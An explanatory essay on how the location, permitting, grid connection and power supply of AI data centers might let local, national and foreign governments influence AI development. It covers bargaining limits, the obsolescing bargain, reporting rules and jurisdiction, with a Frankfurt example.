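# How the location and power supply of AI data centers affect who controls AI

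## What does an AI data center need, and who has to approve it?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized computers companies use to make and run AI. It needs land, cooling, a fast data link, chips, and as much electricity as a town or even a large city. Public bodies and utilities control access to most of these through powers that are old and mostly unrelated to AI. A county board votes on zoning, a regulator issues an air permit, and a utility decides when a new customer may draw power. But nobody can run the most capable AI systems without such sites, so policymakers and researchers have begun to ask whether siting (the choice and approval of the place) and power supply could be used to influence how much AI capacity companies build, where, and for whose use. That depends first on what a site needs and who can withhold it.

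### Compute and the size of a site

Compute means computing capacity for training or running AI models. Almost all of it comes from accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), many of them from the American company NVIDIA. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers, which takes thousands of accelerators weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model each time a user asks it something.

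According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research organization Epoch AI, OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 GPUs. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took the equivalent of about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. A 2024 iPad Pro would have needed several hundred thousand years to do the same training. Training compute for the leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run two years after Grok 4 would take roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

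Accelerators exchange results constantly during training, so operators (the companies that run data centers) pack them close together. A rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs is a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. Air cannot remove that much heat, so coolant flows through metal plates on the chips. Companies can split a training run between sites, but each added link between them is another possible point of failure, and Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two years.

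In late November 2026, the largest AI data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI put it at 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power (power for the computing hardware alone) and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW, due in 2028. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, a run on 2.5 million H100-equivalents would take about 2,100 MW, or 2.1 gigawatts (GW), roughly twice the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, so the real need may be lower, but it would still be far more than an ordinary data center uses.

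### How many accelerators can 100 megawatts run?

If a site with the right to draw 100 MW is filled with NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin systems, some of the power still goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that total site power at full load is 1.4 times IT power by default, and 1.2 times for the biggest cloud companies, which waste less. Dividing 100 MW by 1.4 leaves 71.4 MW for computing hardware. Dividing again by 1.14, Epoch AI's factor for network switches and other equipment outside the main racks, leaves about 62.7 MW for the racks. That factor is based on the previous chip generation. NVIDIA rates one Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 GPUs, at 227 kilowatts for planning purposes, so each GPU needs 3.15 kilowatts, including its share of the processors and links around it.

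100 MW ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.14 ÷ 3.15 kW ≈ 20,000 accelerators

A 100 MW data center with the more efficient ratio of 1.2 can power about 23,000 GPUs. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's product specification, lists 1,152 GPUs for every 5 MW, or 23,040 at 100 MW.

The number of GPUs a site can run also depends on its design and climate. NVIDIA advertises up to 40 percent more GPUs within the same power limit if the operator designs the site for warm (45°C) cooling liquid and uses software to move unused power between racks. That is a vendor's best case, and the potential gain is smaller for training than for inference. Cooling also uses power that could otherwise run chips. A site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, whereas one in Arizona would need it for much of the year.

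### What companies look for

Developers mostly look for power they can get soon. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, models the finances of a 100 MW site in ten countries. It estimates that a one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or roughly 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, while a doubling of the electricity price costs $441 million. Land accounts for about 1 percent of capital spending, and permit fees for less. A Wall Street analyst told the researchers, "Power rules everything right now." The estimate assumes that customers keep paying high prices for compute. If demand weakened, a year's delay would cost less and cheap electricity would matter more. While demand holds, though, an official who can delay or speed up a project by a year has far more influence over it than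 one who can only charge a fee.

Land, network access and water also limit where a data center can be built. Nichols (2025), in *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for American town planners, reports that recent projects use 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, so a 100 MW site needs 50 to 150 acres. It also needs high-speed fiber and, if it cools by evaporation, perhaps hundreds of thousands of gallons of water a day. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to sort company reports, policy documents and press coverage, and found recurring reasons for choosing a region: plentiful renewable energy, mature grids and fiber networks, a cool climate, and stable policy. These texts record the reasons companies give, which may present the companies favorably. In the United States, many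 of the largest projects have gone to the Midwest and the South, where Epoch AI points to natural gas and lighter regulation as attractions.

AI data centers need to be near their users much less than data centers once did. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so an answer from Texas reaches New York, 2,500 kilometers away, in 12.5 milliseconds and Tokyo in about 50. A model that writes 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, so the reader will not notice the extra delay. In training, no user is waiting. Location can still matter for inference in self-driving cars or AI-driven video games, where a fraction of a second can make a difference, and some countries' rules on where data may be kept can require inference to stay inside their borders. Even so, few big sites are remote. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation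 for the International Energy Agency (IEA), counted 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people. This is probably more because cities have substations, fiber and workers than because being closer to users reduces delay.

### The approvals, step by step

A project usually starts with several candidate sites. Specialist firms often handle the early work, seeking permits in more than one place at once and selling a ready site to a technology company. The town or county decides on **land and zoning**, and its own code determines how much discretion it has. The National League of Cities' *Community Strategies to Address Data Center Development and Operation* describes three approval routes. Under "by right" approval, a project that meets the zoning rules goes ahead without a hearing. A conditional use typically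 needs a public hearing and the consent of a zoning board or commission. A special exception, for a project the zoning does not normally allow, usually involves a hearing and a discretionary review.

Many zoning codes do not mention data centers, so planners treat them as warehouses, and Nichols warns that neighbors may then learn of a 100 MW campus only when construction begins. Some places in Virginia now require more review. Harrisonburg requires a hearing and a city council vote, and Fairfax County applies a special review to data centers above 80,000 square feet in industrial zones. By Nichols's ratios, the buildings of a 100 MW site would cover at least 350,000 square feet. A refusal ends the project on that plot, but a developer with other plots moves on to the next.

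**Environmental and water permits** come from several bodies. Backup diesel generators need an air permit, which state or local regulators in the United States issue under the federal Clean Air Act. Sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face stricter rules. Gigawatt-scale diesel generation could pass that threshold within hours, so in practice diesel is used only for backup. City governments often decide on water. In The Dalles, Oregon, the city council voted on the agreement that supplies water to Google's expansion. When a permit is refused, the developer more often redesigns the project than abandons it. For example, it can replace evaporative cooling with air-cooled chillers, which save water but use more electricity and so leave less for chips. Some states require a full environmental impact statement, while others require very little review, and a review of the building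 may leave out the power lines that feed it.

Nobody has good figures for how long the first two steps take. Phillips-Robins and colleagues left these steps out of their timelines because the work is mostly private and hard to compare between countries.

The developer applies to the local utility for a **grid connection**, which is the right and the physical link to draw a set amount of power. The utility, often with the regional grid operator, studies whether the network can carry the load and what it would have to build first. State authorities may have to approve new lines and power plants separately, and in more than 20 US states local governments have no say over large solar or wind projects. Utilities rarely refuse a connection outright. More often, they offer a date many years away, and who should go first in the queue is disputed. A developer facing a long delay can wait, look elsewhere,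 or build on-site generation, meaning power plants that serve the data center directly.

The **power contract** sets the price and terms of the electricity. A utility sells at rates that a state commission approves. In November 2025, Virginia's commission created a rate class under which large customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the distribution and transmission capacity they contract for, as Quartz (2026) reported. Companies can also sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract with a particular producer. They usually negotiate the power contract while the connection request is pending, so this step has no typical duration of its own. If negotiations fail, the operator must find another seller, where the law allows one, or generate its own power.

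**Chips** arrive near the end of construction. An American company doesn't need government approval to buy them for a site in the United States; the seller decides how many each buyer gets and when. Supply is tight. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, the IEA expected a shortage of the fast memory that accelerators need to last at least until the end of 2027. A buyer who can't get enough chips is left with powered halls that are partly empty. For many sites abroad, the US government must also grant an **export license** for the most advanced American chips. How long that takes depends on the country and the deal, and an operator that is refused has to use weaker chips or another country's.

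### The longest wait

Connecting to the grid is now the longest step for most large projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected waits reported by the IEA and local sources, and estimated the time from project approval to first operation themselves. By the time a project is approved, the developer has its major permits and knows where its power will come from.

| Place | Reported wait for a grid connection | Estimated time from approval to first operation |
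|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | up to 10 years | no estimate |
| Germany | up to 7 years | 42 months |
| Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | no estimate |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years | 34 months |
| Kanto region, Japan | more than 5 years | no estimate |
| California | 3 years | no estimate |
| United States overall | 1–3 years | 24 months |
| South Korea | no figure | 40 months |
| United Arab Emirates | no figure | 22 months |

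The estimates in the last column are shorter because they average two cases, one where the operator waits for the grid and one where it starts on its own gas turbines. They also assume a favorable location within each country. That assumption matters in the United States, where Northern Virginia's wait is closer to Germany's than to the American average. Equipment adds to the delay, since a large transformer takes more than two years to arrive in North America and sometimes five. The IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data center capacity planned worldwide for construction by 2030.

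It is uncertain whether on-site gas shortens the wait. Among 20 large US projects, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that first operation took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 with the grid. They raised these estimates to 18 and 30 months because the sample favored fast projects. The IEA doubts that the gain will hold at scale. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, a reliable on-site plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center demands, and only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. The study and the IEA can both be right, because the first companies to try on-site gas found turbines to buy, while large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive.

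The gap between countries also reflects how many bodies have to agree. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, though the 22-month estimate leaves out any delay from the war with Iran. An American project may need several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments to act. No single body can approve the whole project, and a delay at any of them can add a year.

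## Why might control over a site give control over the AI that runs there?

A county can delay a data center for a year, but it takes a longer argument to show that this gives the county influence over the AI inside. Researchers first made that argument about chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI companies also need. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or a published algorithm, and civil liberties rightly limit how far governments can control what people study and whom they work for. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with an owner and a location, and while one company is using it, nobody else can.

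### From chips to buildings

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in big buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count the chips and look up what each can do. And very few companies supply it. Buildings and power have these properties to very different degrees.

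Data centers are, if anything, easier to detect than chips. A 100 MW site needs a substation and a cooling plant that show up in satellite images, and the developer applies for permits and power long before the first chip arrives. Sastry and colleagues add that a determined operator could hide a site underground, at extra cost. But finding a building doesn't reveal which models run in it, and when they wrote, most large data centers held general-purpose computers rather than AI systems.

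Power is easy to measure too, though megawatts convert only roughly into compute, since chips and cooling systems differ in efficiency.

Control over a site is a less precise way to exclude an AI developer than control over a cloud service. A cloud company can shut out one customer and keep serving the rest, but a utility that cuts power to a data center shuts out everyone who uses it, perhaps a hospital as well as the developer.

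The supply of advanced AI chips is concentrated in a few companies, but land and electricity have no such bottleneck. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces. NVIDIA had more than 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs.

### The argument in five premises

Anyone who wants to govern AI through sites therefore needs all of these to be true:

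1. Advanced AI needs a great deal of compute.
2. Most of that compute sits at large, fixed sites.
3. Those sites need public permission.
4. Officials can attach conditions to the permission and enforce them.
5. Companies cannot cheaply go elsewhere.

Training an advanced model takes a lot of compute today, but the amount needed to reach any given level of ability is falling. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites an Epoch AI estimate that it halves every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years. A model like Grok 4, which took the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to train in 2025, would need about 1,600 in 2029. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to compute, those chips would draw 1.3 MW, too little for a planning board to notice. Developers seem to spend the savings on bigger runs, so the most capable models of any year still need the biggest sites.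 Control over those sites can therefore give a hold on the newest systems for a few years, but not a permanent hold on any particular ability. Running one copy of a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it, so a published or stolen model no longer depends on the site where it was trained.

Companies might also stop using large sites. Sastry and colleagues concede that training spread across many data centers would be harder to detect. But each part would still need a building and a power supply, so splitting a project would require more permits unless the pieces were small enough to escape attention. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, has set a threshold of 50 MW for its planned rules on computing sites, according to *NERC Computational Load Standards* (2026), a presentation by Texas RE, its regional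 partner in Texas. A one-gigawatt project would need more than 20 sites, with fast links among them, to keep each site below that threshold. A small developer would struggle to do this, but it is more plausible for a company that already runs dozens of data centers.

Official permission is sometimes a formality. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Where zoning allows a data center "by right", approval is automatic, so officials have nothing to bargain with. Lawmakers can require a discretionary review instead, as some Virginia localities have done, but they have to act before the developer applies.

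I find conditions the weakest link legally.

A zoning board may regulate noise and traffic, and a utility may protect its network, but neither has an obvious right to decide which models a tenant trains, and neither has staff who could tell which ones it trains. Their conditions may also bind the wrong company. The New Republic points out that firms such as Equinix and Digital Realty lease out only the building, which insulates the technology company inside from complaints. A landlord can pass conditions on in the lease, and officials can keep their conditions close to a purpose the law already gives them. *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026), a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, would offer faster grid connections to data centers that accept binding security controls. The justification is grid reliability, because thousands of GPUs can drop or resume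 gigawatts of demand in a fraction of a second, and an attacker who controlled them could do this on purpose. The controls would therefore cover the systems that interact with the grid, but not the safety of the models.

American developers routinely avoid political and bureaucratic obstacles by building in friendly states, a practice Phillips-Robins and colleagues call "jurisdictional arbitrage." But an alternative site may open later or have more expensive electricity, which gives the preferred host some bargaining power.

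### How much can a host demand?

Suppose a company prefers one site and has a second in reserve. It will accept the first host's conditions as long as they cost less than switching would. A host can therefore impose a condition only up to what the company would lose by taking its next-best site:

highest acceptable cost of conditions = value at this site − value at the next-best site

Suppose a 100 MW American site is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. The next-best site would open a year later and have to pay twice as much for electricity, but customers would pay the same for compute from either. By the estimates of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the delay would cost $550 million and the higher electricity price $441 million. If these losses simply add up, the limit is $991 million, about a tenth of the site's value.

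That would pay for a lot. If inspections cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, they would total $60 million over the model's 12-year life cycle. Giving 5 percent of the compute to public researchers would cost far more. In the same model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the site's value. If a 5 percent fall reduces the value by the same amount, giving away that compute would cost around $850 million. The company would accept reluctantly.

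If a second host offers a site that opens only three months later, with electricity at the same price, the limit drops to $178 million. The first host could still require inspections, but not the free compute. A three-month review to check whether the company meets the conditions would use up the entire amount. If the rival also offers tax breaks typical of American states, worth $338 million, and the first host offers none, the limit becomes negative. The first host would then have to pay about $160 million to keep the project, even if it imposed no conditions.

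Hosts can escape this by acting together. If both impose the same condition, it costs the company the same at either site and so doesn't affect the choice between them. How much the hosts can demand then depends on the best site outside their agreement. For a condition that applied across the United States, that site might be in the United Arab Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a site there 3.5 percent above an American one if they ignore the war with Iran, and 1.7 percent below it if the war is short. If the war is short, a national condition could cost at most about $170 million per 100 MW before the Emirates became the better choice.

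A host has to guess the limit, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate its alternatives. Some new rules would help hosts guess, although officials wrote them to weed out speculative requests. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2025), Texas Senate Bill 6 requires developers to disclose whether they have also applied to other utilities in the state. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, sought views in June 2026 on requiring similar disclosure, according to Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*.

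### A few chip governments, thousands of site authorities

The same limit explains why governments have more control through chips than through sites. The factories and machines needed to make chips are in a handful of places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If a company cannot get a license for the best American chips, its next-best option is much worse, whereas a company turned away by one US county can try another of the more than 3,000 in the country.

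Site authorities have two advantages over those who control the supply of chips. First, an American company needs no license to buy chips for a site at home, but it already has to seek zoning approval, air permits and a grid connection. About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Second, a chip supplier's control mostly ends at delivery, unless governments adopt proposals for controls built into the chips, while a utility supplies electricity for as long as the site runs.

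### Does the host grow stronger once the site is built?

Before construction, the company can still walk away. Raymond Vernon, an American economist, argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that bargaining power shifts to the host government afterward. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out his reasoning. The host offers generous terms at first because the company could invest in several countries. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine or an oil field, it cannot take the asset away, and local firms gradually learn to do the same work. The host then raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the asset. Vernon's theory became known as the obsolescing bargain because the original deal goes out of date.

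The wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s fitted the theory well, though companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. Manufacturing fitted the theory much less well. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and did not find the built-in shift in bargaining power toward the host country that he saw in mining and oil. Host countries still depended on the parent companies for the new technology their factories needed. In Mexico, the government was strongest when foreign carmakers first wanted to enter the market, and its bargaining power weakened once they had ties to local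 firms.

A data center's building and grid connection can last for decades and cannot move, but its computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost and ages fast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that operators replace chips every four years, and Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) gives a range of three to seven years for computing equipment in general.

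The host's power over the company should therefore rise and fall with each generation of chips. It is greatest just after new chips arrive, when a 100 MW site can earn nearly $200 million a month and the equipment loses value even while idle. Every four years, and so twice over 12 years, the company has to decide whether to refill the building. If the host has demanded too much, the company may leave it empty. A long queue for electricity elsewhere helps the host, because the company would be giving up a connection that might take years to replace and that another tenant might gladly take over.

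Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare today's deals for national AI systems with the concessions that once gave Western companies exclusive rights to oil-bearing land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that oil companies came for a resource already in the ground, while AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. This put oil producers in a better position than governments that host data centers. A government that seized an oil field still had the oil, but one that seized a data center would have aging chips and AI that would fall behind without the developer's updates.

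Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts to members of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could gain influence if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. Making the threat would probably benefit a host more than carrying it out, since a host that carried it out would have trouble attracting the next generation of chips.

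### What can the host get for its bargaining power?

A host with a strong position still has to decide what to ask for, and some things are much easier to get than others.

| What the decision may change | What a host can do | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | Refuse a site or cap its power | Capacity built elsewhere; chips that do more per megawatt |
| Timing | Speed up or delay approval | Sites the company already runs |
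| Place | Keep a project out or steer it to a chosen area | Users and developers who connect from anywhere |
| Ownership | Require a local partner or a public stake | Ownership of the models |
| Use | Reserve compute for some users or forbid some work | The same work done at another site |
| What outsiders can see | Require reports and inspections | Activity that reports leave out |

Whoever approves a site directly controls where and when the data center is built. Their decision changes the total amount of compute only if the project ends up smaller, later or canceled, not if it just moves to another county. Control over who owns the data center and who uses it requires further contracts, and someone to enforce them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that host governments can require local partners, tax operators and enforce rules on where data stays, but they accept that a host does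 not automatically control the models trained in its territory. A finished model is a set of files that its developer can copy to another country over the site's own fiber link.

### Asking what a site will run

Reporting is among the easiest conditions for a company to meet, so even a host in a weak position may be able to require it. Some AI safety advocates propose requiring reports when a developer requests a very large grid connection. The operator would have to disclose whether the site will train or run leading models, who its main customers are, what security standards apply, and how to shut it down in an emergency. The utility would pass the answers to an agency able to judge them rather than judge them itself.

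Some electricity suppliers already ask what their customers use computers for. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate and separate connection terms for cryptocurrency mining. In the United States, draft standards that NERC (2026) presented in August would require operators of large computing sites to report the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of their equipment and update the information at least every 13 months. Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, suggested sorting the equipment into five categories, with AI training separate from inference on GPUs. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* reports that a NERC alert in May had already called for updates when a site shifts from one computational use to another.

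NERC wants this information to predict how sites will behave during a grid disturbance. The information would go to grid planners, and the drafts do not call for the names of customers or models. The narrow purpose also gives companies a way to resist. Uptime Institute urged NERC to judge changes at the point where the site meets the grid, because electrical equipment there can smooth out most effects of new computers. If NERC agrees, an operator could switch a hall from inference to training without triggering a new study, although the regular updates might still record the switch. The Institute for Progress expected no enforceable duties on computing sites before 2028.

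*Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress create a separate reporting requirement. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, would collect data on each data center's electricity use, counting training and inference separately. This would avoid stretching a grid rule to cover AI policy. Congress could also write the requirement to cover sites that run entirely on their own turbines, which a disclosure rule for grid connections would miss because those sites never request a connection.

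## Which government has authority over a data center?

When an American company builds a data center in Texas, every government with direct authority over the site is American. When it builds near Frankfurt, Germany has authority over the site and the United States has authority over the company, and the two governments may want different things. What a country's companies do can differ widely from what happens on its soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

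### Territory and nationality

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce rules. International law recognizes several grounds for jurisdiction, and two matter most for data centers. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes data center operators as "jurisdictional hooks" that give an operator's home country a legal basis for acting on a site in another country. The home government could require the operator to keep records of its AI customers, check what they say about their compute use, or enforce rules against them.

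A government can usually enforce its laws more easily on data centers in its own territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) notes that a state may struggle to enforce laws that cover computers abroad, because other states can contest them. German police with a warrant can enter a data center in Frankfurt, while American agents need German consent. But the agents may not need to enter if the company running the data center has staff in Seattle who can copy the files remotely.

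In 2013, American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that the warrant had no force outside the United States, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter article by ciphertalk, reports that Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that it would keep data stored in France from US authorities. China also has laws that require its companies to hand over data they hold abroad to the government.

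By contrast, Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognizes a foreign court's order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company can therefore receive an American order that European law forbids it to obey. Richardson and colleagues say that whether a legal claim becomes actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. In practice, the outcome depends largely on which government can do the company more harm.

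The CLOUD Act helps investigators obtain stored data in criminal cases, but it doesn't give anyone the power to decide which models a data center trains or to shut the data center down.

### Three ways to measure a country's compute

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three questions that governments often treat as one: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries the data centers' owners are from, and which countries the accelerator vendors are from. The study covers nine public cloud providers, companies that rent computers to outside customers. Together, the nine hold about 70 percent of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

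Cloud providers group their data centers into regions, clusters of linked buildings in one area, and customers choose which region to use. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 regions, of which 132, spread over 33 countries, had accelerators. Customers could rent accelerators suited to training in 24 of these countries, while the other nine had only accelerators suited to inference. The EU had 27 of the regions with accelerators, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

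American companies ran 87 of the same regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. At least 61 of the American-run regions must therefore be outside the United States, and foreign companies must run at least 21 of the EU's 27. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had both the data centers and a domestic provider to run them, although the census left out small local firms. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a data graphic based on the research, lists the United States and China as the only countries with accelerator chips from domestic suppliers, and attributes more than 95 percent of the total to American chipmakers.

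A count of regions does not show how large they are, however. In an earlier census, from October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 27 regions with GPUs in China and 22 in the United States. Eight of the American regions offered the H100, then NVIDIA's best chip for training, but none of the Chinese regions did. The people they interviewed also expected American regions to have more chips of any given type. Neither census includes private clusters such as Colossus 2.

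Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), the newest estimate of national shares, counts chips rather than cloud regions. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The US has only a fifth of the cloud regions with accelerators, so counting regions badly understates its share of compute. The estimate relies on customs records, which work well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Ho (2026), reporting on the data for Taiwan's yam News, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the world's chips by number, but they were weaker.

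*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put the Chinese share higher, at 15 percent. That figure came from adding up the performance of known supercomputers, so the difference between 15 and 10 percent may reflect the method rather than a decline. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure especially uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

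Ownership of compute is just as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This figure is close to the share located in the United States only by coincidence, since the five companies keep some of their chips abroad and other companies own chips in the United States. Epoch AI also notes that most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use to train and run them.

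### Who runs the data centers outside the United States?

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far the nationality principle could extend American authority. Between April and September 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They checked the sources by hand, searched further where the tool found nothing clear, and recorded who paid for, built, supplied and operated each project. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there.

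| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Companies from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Chinese companies, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects accounted for almost half of the total value. Many governments had presented local data centers as a way to gain digital sovereignty, but foreign companies often operated the largest ones.

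American companies' 48 percent share of investment is best read as a minimum for this sample, because they may also run some of the projects without a known operator. If they ran all of those projects, their share would be 84 percent. Among projects with a known operator, it was about 75 percent.

Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. The data measure investment rather than compute, although the same sum buys different amounts of compute in different countries, and many projects had no published investment figure. Some of the planned projects may never open. China discloses little about its data centers, so the American share is probably too high. The search question was limited to sovereign projects and partnerships with large companies, so it was likely to miss ordinary commercial sites that nobody described in those terms. The data also stop in 2024, before most of the recent large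 agreements with Gulf states.

To estimate American authority worldwide, Richardson and colleagues started with a market research firm's figure that 54 percent of compute capacity was in the United States. They then added the American-run share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

Their figure for AI data centers, which uses 56 percent instead of 48, is 80 percent. A rough update with Epoch AI's newer shares gives about 82 percent, assuming that 72 percent of AI compute is in the United States, 10 percent is in China and out of American operators' reach, and American companies run 56 percent of the remaining 18 percent. The US government has some legal claim over that 82 percent. The share whose use it could dictate immediately is surely smaller, because host countries would have to tolerate its orders for sites abroad, and even at home it needs a law that authorizes them.

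### An American data center near Frankfurt

A hypothetical 100 MW data center near Frankfurt has about 20,000 NVIDIA accelerators. An American cloud company runs it through a German subsidiary, and a French AI developer rents most of the chips.

German authorities decide on permits for a data center in Germany, and German courts can order a search or the seizure of its servers. EU rules on personal data and AI also apply. The German government could stop a training run there, by force if necessary. The developer might already have copied its files to another country, but it would lose the use of the site.

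The United States can also exert authority over the data center because the operator's parent company is American. The subsidiary is legally German, but the CLOUD Act depends on who controls the data. If the American parent can retrieve the French developer's files, an American court can order it to hand them over. The US government could also sanction the French developer, and the parent would then have to drop it as a customer or face penalties at home. Germany could object, fine the subsidiary or even take over the building. If it took over the building, it would have thousands of accelerators but not the cloud company's engineers or the software that manages them. A government can therefore stop a data center on its territory much more easily than it can keep one running against the operator's wishes.

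The US government also has leverage through the chips. If it refused an export license for their replacements, the data center would gradually fall behind newer ones elsewhere. A German or French cloud company would face the same problem, since it would almost certainly use American-designed chips.

American companies now sell "sovereign" services to customers who worry about this. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, covers services from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and OpenAI. It finds that they can increase domestic control over infrastructure, data and the local use of models, but often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers rather than end that dependence. If local staff at the Frankfurt site held the encryption keys, for example, the American parent could no longer read the files. This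 would improve privacy, but the parent could still withdraw its software updates, and replacement chips would still come from an American vendor. Rules on who may own a cloud provider, which the EU has taken up, address the operator's nationality more directly but don't reduce the dependence on American chips.

### Data embassies

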